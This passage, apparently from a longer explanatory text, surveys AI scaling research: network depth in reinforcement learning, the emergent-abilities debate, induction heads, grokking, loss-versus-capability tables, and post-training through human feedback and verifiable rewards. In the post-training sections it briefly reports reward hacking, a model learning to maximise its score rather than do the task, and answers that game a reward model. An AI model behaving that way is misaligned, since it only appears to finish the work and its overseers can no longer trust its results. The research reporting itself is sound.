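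Such agents usually have networks of about four layers. Wang and colleagues tried up to 1,024, and the extra depth changed how a simulated humanoid behaved:

- With 4 layers, it fell over or threw itself towards the goal.
- With 16 layers, it walked upright.
- With 64 layers, in a harder course with a wall in the way, it struggled and collapsed.
- With 256 layers, it learned to vault over the wall.

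Increasing the depth from 4 layers to 64 multiplied the time spent near the goal by 2 to 50, depending on the task. At the greatest depth, the two networks that compare actions with goals had 1,024 layers, but the network that chose actions was kept at 512 because training became unstable when it was deeper.

Depth mattered more than the number of parameters. Going from 4 to 8 layers worked better than making each layer eight times wider, even though the wider network had more than ten times as many parameters. In language models, by contrast, Kaplan and colleagues found that a network's shape hardly mattered. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms gained nothing from extra layers on the same tasks, and some got worse. The contrastive method also benefited little from depth when it learned from a fixed set of recordings.

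Another experiment by Wang and colleagues helps explain why. One agent collected experience, and a deep network and a shallow one both learned from it. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collecting agent was also deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow, because it had explored too little. The larger networks therefore changed what the agents learned partly by changing the experience they collected. This required an algorithm that could use the depth and a simulator that could supply unlimited practice.

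### Where labels are still needed

For ordinary photographs, pretraining no longer needs labels or captions to produce useful features. It still needs carefully chosen pictures, and people still have to supply the names, because a network trained only on pictures cannot learn that the striped animal is called a zebra. DINOv3 gained this link afterwards from a text network trained on captions, and the result was slightly worse than SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder at classifying whole pictures.

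Training without labels is most valuable where captions barely exist. For example, *HERO* (2026) applies DINOv3's method, including Gram anchoring, to microscope images of tissue for cancer research. Whisper's approach, by contrast, depends on transcripts, which are scarce in many languages.

Recorded actions are the scarce resource in training robots. V-JEPA 2 was trained on a million hours of existing video, but it learned the effects of a robot arm's movements from 62 hours of recordings of people operating a robot by remote control. More computing power doesn't produce such recordings unless a simulator can stand in for the real world.

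## From 2022: whether new abilities appear suddenly as models grow

Large language models can do things that smaller models of the same design cannot, just as the simulated humanoid could vault over a wall only when its network was deep enough. Since 2022, researchers have argued about whether language models gain these abilities without warning. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but predicting the effect of more compute also requires knowing what a model with that loss will be able to do.

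### Scores that leave chance

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper plots published test results for several families of models against training compute. Scores for an emergent ability stay near chance over a long range of compute, then climb well above chance.

One of their examples is a test of adding, subtracting and multiplying two- and three-digit numbers. The smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Another is Word in Context, the test of word meanings that the full GPT-3 failed, perhaps because it reads only from left to right. But Google's PaLM, which also reads from left to right, did much better than chance once Google had enlarged it from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters. The larger PaLM used about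 eight times GPT-3's compute, which was enough to overcome what had looked like a flaw in the design.

| Ability | Model in which it appeared | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
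| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Adding 8-digit numbers with written working | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |

Researchers had fine-tuned the tiny LaMDA model to write out the intermediate steps of each sum, which improved answers in models of this size and larger. Without such training, GPT-3 needed more than 250 times as much compute as the tiny model to start solving three-digit sums. So the amount of compute at which a skill appears is not fixed, and Wei and colleagues expected better data to lower it too.

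Larger models did not always do better. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen to trip up GPT-3, no version of GPT-3 beat guessing. DeepMind's Gopher beat guessing only at its largest size, 280 billion parameters. On dozens of other tasks, even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than guessing.

People who call an ability emergent may mean that it appears suddenly, that nobody could have predicted it from smaller models, or that the larger model works in a different way. One of these can be true without the others. Water freezes suddenly and ice behaves quite differently from water, but we can predict from the temperature when water will freeze. Wei and colleagues claimed that abilities appear suddenly, and inferred that they are unpredictable because nobody can extrapolate from small models that show no sign of them.

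### All-or-nothing marking

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that small models often do show signs of the ability, but the scoring hides them. Suppose a model must produce a ten-digit number and gets no credit unless every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole number right with probability p¹⁰.

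| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance of getting the whole number right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

The number of wrong digits falls by one at every step, while the all-or-nothing score barely moves at first and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the effect. On a test of 100 questions, a model that gets each digit right 60 per cent of the time will score zero more often than not.

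GPT-3's results on three-digit addition fit this account quite well. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports scores of 1 per cent for the model with 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion. If each answer had three independent digits, the chance of getting a digit right would be the cube root of the score, or 22, 43 and 93 per cent. Roughly doubling the model from 6 to 13 billion parameters therefore added 21 percentage points, and the nearly four doublings from 13 to 175 billion added 50. The calculation is crude because carrying a 1 makes the digits depend on one another, but on this measure there is no sudden jump at 175 billion parameters.

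Schaeffer and colleagues ran this kind of check on OpenAI's models. When they counted how many digits were wrong instead of how many answers were perfect, the scores improved smoothly with size. When they asked more questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance. Over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, came from two ways of scoring. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only when the model ranks the right option first.

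The researchers also produced an "emergent ability" on purpose. They trained autoencoders of different sizes on small photographs, and the reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the photographs whose error was below a strict cutoff, the ability to reconstruct pictures seemed to appear suddenly in the larger networks.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the argument about scoring. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in models whose ordinary scores had not moved. But the argument concerns how an ability grows, and the jump can still matter to users, since someone who needs a correct sum has little use for a model that gets nine digits out of ten.

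### Plotting ability against loss

Sudden jumps on multiple-choice tests are harder to explain away, because these tests have no long answers in which small errors can multiply. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested whether such jumps remain under less all-or-nothing scoring. They trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, and the team tested them on 12 sets of questions repeatedly during training.

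Models of different sizes that reached the same loss got nearly the same scores. On eight of the tests, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems, every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then its scores began to climb. Du and colleagues suspect that scores on these four rose later because the tests are harder. Scores on a reading test with the same multiple-choice format as the exams rose from the start, but that test's questions came with an article that contained the answers.

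For the exam questions, they also replaced accuracy with the probability the model assigned to the right option. This measure can rise by small amounts, but it too stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2.

The Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used, did improve earlier. It is the sum, over all the options, of the squared difference between the model's probability and the truth (1 for the right option and 0 for the others), so lower is better. A model that knows nothing and gives each of four options 25 per cent scores

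0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

On a question with four options, a model that puts all its probability on one option at random gets a Brier score of 0 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong, which averages 1.5. Spreading the probability evenly across the options would halve that to 0.75, even though the model would be no better at picking the right answer. Du and colleagues found that Brier scores were no better than 0.75 until the threshold.

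This is good evidence that all-or-nothing scoring is not the whole explanation. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, whose survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) covers around 100 papers, also question whether smoother scoring removes the jumps in general. But Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve rather than a leap, since scores rose gradually after the threshold. They tried the gentler measures only on the exams, not on the mathematics. The figure of 2.2 also applies only to their own text and way of splitting it into tokens.

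If abilities follow loss, more compute is one of several ways to reach them. Loss falls smoothly as a model grows, so at some size it drops below 2.2, and an ability that depends on loss will look as if it depends on size. More text or better text can lower the loss too. For example, Meta's LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters beat the full GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute, thanks to more text and better filtering.

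### Induction heads

Some researchers have proposed that many emergent abilities are really one ability, that of using the examples in a prompt. As Krakauer and colleagues describe the argument, larger models get steadily better at this, and the improvement then shows up on many tests at once. A simple form of this skill has a known mechanism, which does appear abruptly.

In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a transformer that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose an article mentions a keeper called Nala Otieno, and many sentences later the name "Nala" comes up again. Two attention operations in different layers work together to predict "Otieno":

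1. In an earlier layer, each word attends to the word just before it and copies some information about it. The numbers for "Otieno" now also record that "Nala" came before.
2. In a later layer, the new "Nala" produces a query that matches the keys of words that followed "Nala" earlier. The induction head attends to "Otieno", copies it, and so raises its probability of coming next.

The mechanism works for names that the model never met in training, because it depends on the repetition and not on the words themselves.

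Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model gains from context by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. Early in training, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, this gain rose sharply and then stayed almost constant. Induction heads formed in the same short period, while the overall loss curve showed only a small bump. Single-layer networks, which cannot chain the two operations an induction head needs, showed no jump until the researchers altered the design so that one layer was enough. This is strong evidence that induction heads cause the gain in small networks. For large networks, the evidence is mostly that the two changes coincide.

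So a network can change abruptly inside even when its loss curve is smooth. But this change happens at a certain point in training, in models with only two layers as well as in models with billions of parameters, so it cannot by itself explain why the ability to do Word in Context appeared only with PaLM.

### Delayed generalisation on clock arithmetic

A more striking delay appears in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 training a small transformer on half of all possible division problems with numbers that wrap around at 97. Within 1,000 training steps, it got nearly all of its training problems right but failed on the other half. After close to a million steps, it could do those too. They called this late improvement "grokking".

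Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) analyzed a one-layer transformer that had learned to add numbers on a scale that wraps around at 113. It turned each number into an angle and added the angles. On a 12-hour clock, for example, seven o'clock is at 210 degrees, and eight hours is a turn of 240. The total is 450 degrees, which is the same position as 90, or three o'clock.

The network then gave each possible answer a score, the cosine of the angle between that answer and the total. On the clock, the answer 3 scores 1 and the answer 4 scores 0.87, which is too close to separate them clearly. The network therefore used several clocks that ran at different speeds. On a clock whose hand moves five times as far for each hour, 3 still scores 1 but 4 scores −0.87. Adding the scores from both clocks gives 2 for the answer 3 and 0 for the answer 4.

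Nanda and colleagues also watched this method develop. The network first memorised its training problems. Over thousands of further steps it gradually built the clocks, but its answers to new problems stayed bad because the memorised answers still interfered. Weight decay, which keeps shrinking every parameter, favoured the clocks because they could solve the training problems with smaller parameters than memorisation needed. Once weight decay had removed the memorised answers, performance on new problems improved quickly.

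The score jumped, but the mechanism behind it had grown steadily, and a researcher who knew what to measure could have predicted the jump. In this case the network did come to work differently, using a short general method instead of a long list. Extra compute and weight decay brought about the change without new data.

Large language models don't learn in quite the same way. They usually have far more text than they can memorise, whereas the small transformers trained on the same few thousand problems repeatedly. Du and colleagues suggest that a language model may still master some patterns, such as addition, as the small transformers did, while it is far from fitting the rest of its text.

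### When the jump is luck

Most published curves show only one trained model at each size because training is expensive, but a different random start can produce a different result. In 2020 Thomas McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same labelled sentences, changing only the random elements. All 100 versions did about equally well on ordinary test sentences. But their accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent when they had to recognise that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor".

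Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025) showed how such luck can make an ability seem to appear at a threshold size. They trained small transformers many times on tasks such as counting, then tested them on sequences longer than any in the training data. Runs tended to either succeed or fail, with few results in between. The share of successful runs changed gradually as the networks grew.

Suppose, for example, that networks of four increasing sizes learn a task in 10, 30, 70 and 90 per cent of runs. The chance of success rises steadily, but a researcher who trains one network of each size sees only whether each passes or fails. The chance that the two smaller networks fail and the two larger ones pass is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9, or 40 per cent. The chance that the results switch exactly once, from failure to success, anywhere in the series is 74 per cent. The researcher would probably then report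 a threshold, and someone repeating the experiment might find it at a different size.

This explanation doesn't depend on the choice of score, and it fits abilities that individual networks either have or lack. Averaging over many training runs would reveal the effect, but that isn't feasible with the largest models, so nobody can say how much luck contributed to the jumps in GPT-3 or PaLM.

### Emergent abilities and emergent intelligence

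Krakauer and colleagues, who study complex systems, think that most of this debate misuses the word "emergence". In physics, it refers to a new and simpler level of description that works by itself, whether or not anything happens suddenly. For example, engineers can use water's pressure and density to predict how it flows, without tracking molecules.

By this standard, even a sharp rise in test scores can never establish emergence. Krakauer and colleagues look for signs such as compressed internal representations, a new set of basic building blocks, and skills that carry over to different tasks. They also note that language models absorb an enormous amount of human knowledge in training. A computer program may fail until someone writes its last loop and then work perfectly, but nobody would call that emergence. Similarly, if training builds an ability into a model piece by piece, a late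 jump in the score may only mean that the last piece is in place.

They accept a few results as candidates. In one study they cite, the loss dropped sharply as the model formed an internal representation of grammar. A transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello formed an internal representation of the board, though later work described it as a large collection of rules of thumb. The clocks in Nanda's network are too narrow a case to settle much about language models, but they meet the standard better than either of these results, because the network replaces thousands of memorised sums with a few waves.

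Krakauer and colleagues then separate emergent abilities from emergent intelligence. A pocket calculator is very capable, but it cannot adapt its method for square roots to a new kind of problem. By "intelligence" they mean solving a wide range of problems with a few compact ideas and little effort, as when a physicist recognises the same inverse-square law in gravity, electricity and sound. People can also learn a method from a sentence of instruction, without long practice. On this view, language models had at best shown emergent abilities, and adding more of these would not amount to intelligence.

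The distinction helps separate narrow systems from general ones, since a system with many skills may still be unable to handle a new one. But the definition combines breadth with efficiency. Most people would call a system general if it solved every problem it was given, but it would not meet this definition if it used a great deal of resources to do so. Prompting also weakens the claim about instruction, because GPT-3 could restore scrambled words far more often after a few examples, with no change to its parameters.

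### Forecasting a named ability

If the score is a smooth quantity raised to a high power, taking logarithms should make it predictable. The logarithm of p¹⁰ is ten times the logarithm of p, so it changes steadily even where the score looks flat. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes a forecast based on this idea. Before GPT-4 had finished training, the company used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict accurately how often it would solve a set of programming problems.

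Small models may solve so few problems that their measured success rate is zero, which has no logarithm. In 2023, Shengding Hu and colleagues solved this by letting the models attempt each problem a huge number of times, so that they could measure even a tiny success rate. They then forecast the programming score of a model with 2.4 billion parameters almost exactly.

These successes concern abilities that people had already chosen to measure, and they don't extend to every test. The earlier study by Lourie and colleagues found predictable improvement in only 39 per cent of tasks. Scores on some of the others got worse with scale or showed no trend.

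### Which abilities came at which loss

In November 2026 Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 and said which abilities had come with them. OpenAI measured the losses on its internal code, which it had kept out of training. The table uses the values in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), from the German news site KIberblick. The middle column converts each loss into the typical (geometric average) probability that the model gave to the actual next token.

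| Loss | Typical probability | Model | What came with it, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Current models | Large advances in computer security and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | A newer model | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
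| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | None yet | Further abilities that would change the field |

The middle column changes very little, considering how much the abilities changed. This may be partly because small improvements compound, as in the ten-digit example. Over 100 tokens, a difference in loss of 0.15 multiplies the probability of the whole passage by e¹⁵, or about 3 million. A proof or a long program also needs many correct steps in a row, so a slightly better predictor could finish work that its predecessor almost never finished. Predicting a passage exactly is a different task from solving a problem, though, so the factor of 3 million should not be taken literally.

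In mathematics, the change seemed abrupt to the people who saw it. According to KIberblick, Pachocki reported that soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-standing problems appeared one after another in a single chat thread. A proof of an open problem either works or doesn't, and all-or-nothing marking produces this kind of jump, which is also the kind that matters most in practice.

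The table cannot show that a loss of 0.76 was enough for these results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although post-training improved the products enormously. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives a clearer example, in which GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The finding by Du and colleagues that equal loss means equal ability therefore applies to base models with similar training, not to finished products. To find out how much the lower loss contributed to the mathematics results, OpenAI would have to give base models with losses of 0.91 and 0.76 the same post-training and compare them.

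There are doubts about the measurements too. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not allow for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens after GPT-4. OpenAI acknowledges that it had only a small amount of text to test on. That matters most for the recent trend. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before.

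Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, responded that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would fall where on this scale. The published record seems to support this. OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's loss and its score on selected programming problems, but Pachocki matched the abilities to the losses after the models existed. No ability is listed in the table's only row about the future. Pachocki doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and thinks it's possible that nobody is testing for it today.

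As it stands, that forecast has the same weakness that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin found in the strong scaling hypothesis, because almost any impressive result would seem to confirm it. Pachocki is a little more specific about AI research itself, where he thinks a run of discoveries like the one in mathematics is possible from 2027. Nobody knows how low the loss on this code can go. Pachocki points out that if the limit is close, even small further reductions could correspond to large gains in ability.

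## From 2022: computing moves to learning from feedback

OpenAI's published losses describe base models, which only continue text. If a keeper types "How do I weigh an otter?", a base model may well continue with a list of more questions about otters, because many web pages contain such lists. Examples in the prompt can get the model to answer, as they did with GPT-3, but nothing in pretraining favours an answer over more questions. Developers solved this with post-training, which relied first on human judgements and later on automatic scores.

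### Human judgements return

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the problem as a mismatch between objectives. Predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following instructions helpfully and safely, and a bigger model only gets better at the first. Their team at OpenAI hired 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 further in three steps:

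1. The contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them by ordinary supervised learning.
2. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers from best to worst. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict their preferences.
3. The model answered 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

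The reward model gives each answer a number, which it turns into a prediction:

chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73 per cent. Once the model predicts human rankings well, it can score any number of new answers without further human work.

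The contractors preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of the original GPT-3 85 per cent of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion, so for following instructions, the extra training mattered more than a hundredfold difference in size. For the largest model, this training took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

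This was a return to labels, but of a different kind. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned two other versions of GPT-3, each on a big public collection of labelled language tasks. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to a common baseline 73 per cent of the time, and the other two models 27 and 30 per cent of the time. InstructGPT could also answer questions about computer code and sometimes follow instructions in other languages, although both were very rare in its feedback data, so it had presumably learned those skills in pretraining.

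### Scores that a program can check

A reward model only imitates the people who ranked the answers, so a model that trains against it for long enough can find answers that score well but people dislike. For some tasks, a program can check the answer instead, by comparing a maths solution with an answer key or running code through tests. The model writes out its working, known as a chain of thought, and gets a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

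In GRPO, a popular version from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and each attempt gets an "advantage":

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose a keeper has 17 buckets of 6 fish and gives 5 otters 9 fish each. How many fish are left?

| Working | Answer | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 6 − 5 × 9 | 57 | 1 | +1.73 |
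| 17 × 6 + 5 × 9 | 147 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 17 × 6 − 9 | 93 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 17 + 6 − 5 | 18 | 0 | −0.58 |

Training then raises the probability of every token in the first attempt and lowers the probability of those in the others. If the model had only these four methods to choose from, all equally likely, the update would multiply each method's weight by e^(step size × advantage). With a step size of 0.1, the correct method's probability would rise from 25 to about 30 per cent. Most versions also limit how much a single update can change any probability.

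If all the attempts fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time. This is also why the method needs pretraining. A network with random parameters and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would produce a particular ten-token solution about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts.

In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that the method could work without example solutions. It trained a base model by rewarding only correct answers and the use of a set format. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. Its working grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to check and revise its steps. But its writing mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek added several thousand worked examples and further rounds of training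 to make the finished product, DeepSeek-R1.

OpenAI says it trained its o-series models with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought. The first, o1, appeared in September 2024 and scored 74 per cent on the same competition, compared with 12 per cent for GPT-4o.

### What kind of label is an answer key?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write that automatic rewards allow training to scale without human labelling. The scoring needs no human labelling, but somebody still has to supply the problems and the right answers, and those answers are labels by the ordinary definition. The mathematics models they studied had trained on two standard collections, one of 8,500 problems that people wrote specially for the purpose and another of problems from school competitions.

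Answer keys and tests are unusually productive labels, though, because more compute can get more learning out of the same human work. A label on a photograph gives the network one answer to copy, while an answer key can score any number of attempts and lets the model find its own method. A set of tests for a program allows even more freedom, because it accepts solutions that its author never thought of.

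Much of that work has moved into building "environments", which combine a task, the tools to do it and a program that scores the result. Anthropic runs thousands of them, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article. Kaplan warns there that intensive training can magnify a single flaw in a reward, so that the model learns to maximise its score instead of doing the task. A reward is fairly easy to get right in mathematics. Pachocki says in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, an interview transcript, that it is much easier to tell whether someone has solved a maths problem than whether they have written good software.

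The scores also carry very little information, as LeCun's cake comparison suggested. If a model makes 64 attempts of 10,000 tokens each, it writes 640,000 tokens and receives at most 64 bits of feedback. Pretraining on the same amount of text, at a loss of 1 nat per token, would expose it to about 920,000 bits. These figures exaggerate the gap, because the 64 bits concern exactly what the developer wants, but they help explain why this stage can use so much computing. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026), Lambert, who develops open models, says that the resources needed are putting complete post-training out of reach for most groups, as happened with pretraining by early 2023.

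### New abilities, or old ones made reliable

If a model can only learn from attempts that succeed, it may not learn to solve any problem it couldn't already solve. Yue and colleagues tested this by giving base models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

An invented example shows why the number of attempts matters. A base model has a 10 per cent chance of solving each of ten problems. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90 per cent chance on six of them and no chance on the other four.

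| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 54% |
| 8 | 57% | 60% |
| 16 | 81% | 60% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 60% |

Real models behaved in much the same way. On every benchmark, the trained models were ahead with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The base models also already assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' working. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes a model more reliable within the limits set by pretraining, and often narrows those limits.

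They contrast reinforcement learning with distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger model's written reasoning. Distillation did let models solve problems they could not solve before. DeepSeek's results also favour distillation. A Qwen base model with 32 billion parameters scored 47.0 per cent on the AIME after reinforcement learning, but 72.6 per cent after imitating DeepSeek-R1.

One reply is that base models are guessing, and that with hundreds of attempts they can reach the right number through faulty working. In June 2025 Xumeng Wen and colleagues had another language model check the working as well as the answer. By that measure, the trained model beat the base model on recent competition problems at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues had already checked for guessing by reading the solutions to the hardest problems themselves. On one test, the base model had produced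 at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved. On the AIME, it had done so for five out of six. Those are small samples, but guessing doesn't seem to explain the whole effect. It explains even less in programming, where a random guess almost never passes every test.

A better reply is that the training runs were too short. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles as well as mathematics and code. On some tasks, the trained model solved problems that the starting model failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest, but on some mathematics tests the range of solvable problems still shrank. Yiyou Sun and colleagues, also in 2025, used programming puzzles that their starting model never solved in 128 attempts. They first gave the model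 partial credit for passing some of the tests. After a long period of almost no success, accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100 per cent. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum can also extend the range of problems a model can solve.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as having an ability. A language model gives almost every text some probability, so with enough attempts it would produce almost any proof. Yue and colleagues accept that their measure becomes meaningless when k, the number of attempts, is huge. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps. If the base model gets each step right half the time, it will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises the chance for each step to 90 per cent, the model will succeed 12 per cent of the time. The base model could already do every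 step, but getting the whole proof from it would have been impractical, because someone would have had to generate about a million attempts and recognise the correct one.

So Yue and colleagues are probably right about the short training runs of early 2025, and their result supports Pachocki's view that other methods mostly use what pretraining provides. But it doesn't show that reinforcement learning can't go beyond that, and they expected that longer training and more interaction with an environment might allow it to.

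### Doing without outside answers

Some researchers have tried to remove the answer key as well. In Absolute Zero (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had one model both invent programming exercises and solve them. It might write a short program and an input, for example, and then have to predict the output. Running the program showed whether the prediction was right. To keep the exercises at a useful level, the inventor's reward was

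1 − share of attempts that succeed, or 0 if none succeed

so an exercise that the model solved in two attempts out of eight earned 0.75. Starting from a single trivial program, a coding model with 7 billion parameters gained about 10 points on average across tests of mathematics and programming. The gain was 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters and 13.2 with 14 billion, so the method worked better in larger models. But a model from Meta's Llama family gained much less than the Qwen models, and the method only covers tasks that a computer can check by running a program.

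Test-time reinforcement learning, which Yuxin Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a vote instead. The model attempts an unlabelled problem many times, and training rewards the attempts that agree with the most common answer. This more than doubled a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on the AIME. The method depends on the model giving the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. If most attempts at the otter problem add the fish instead of subtracting them, training rewards the answer 147 and makes the error more likely. Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues found that prolonged training of this kind can make performance collapse, because giving the same answer to every question guarantees agreement.

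Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, including researchers at Anthropic, looked for agreement across different questions. Their method, internal coherence maximization (2025), searches for labels that the model can predict from one another and that don't contradict each other, so it cannot mark both 57 and 147 as correct answers to the same sum. The model then trains on those labels. This worked about as well as training on the true labels for checking solutions to school maths problems and spotting common misconceptions. The method did no better than chance at judging poems by an arbitrary preference for those that mention the sun, because nothing in pretraining made that preference stand out.

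An experiment by Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) casts doubt on many results of this type. They trained a Qwen mathematics model with random rewards, and its score on a standard test rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 with correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the training must have brought out something the model already had, probably a habit of reasoning in computer code. Models from the Llama and OLMo families showed no such gain. Most of the models that Yue and colleagues tested, and many of those in the label-free studies, were also Qwen models.

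Methods that rely on a vote or on coherence can therefore make good use of knowledge from pretraining, but they cannot detect when the model is consistently wrong. Absolute Zero can, because running the programs provides a check that is independent of the model. It replaces the labels but still needs feedback.

### Twenty-two points at the same loss

Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o with o3 gives an idea of how much post-training adds. He compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, and also included o1 and GPT-4.5. The table uses figures from 机器之心.

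| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI scaled pretraining up by another factor of ten for GPT-4.5, then quietly retired the model. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, while o3 scored 22 more with almost no change in loss. Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year, and other models by 6, on its public version of the index.

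Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss indicates the least it can do, not the most.

Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the 22 points. AI Futures Project's best guess, in *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, is that OpenAI combined reinforcement learning on automatically graded problems with fine-tuning on high-quality data. The reasoning models also do far more computing for each answer. Epoch AI cautions that performance may not have improved as quickly on tasks whose results are hard to check as it has in mathematics and programming.

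*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, November 2026) makes a similar comparison across 19 open reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on recent text and code that none of them could have trained on, then fitted a straight-line formula that predicts the Epoch score from the loss and the release date. At the same loss, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52 per cent as fast (95 per cent confidence interval: 35 to 75 per cent).

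Ivanov got much the same result whether he measured loss on code, web pages or other text. However, the release date is a proxy for everything that improved apart from the loss, including distillation from stronger models, so some of the gain may have come from another company's pretraining. He is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading closed models, or whether it would hold if companies could no longer lower their models' losses.

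### Longer training and longer thinking

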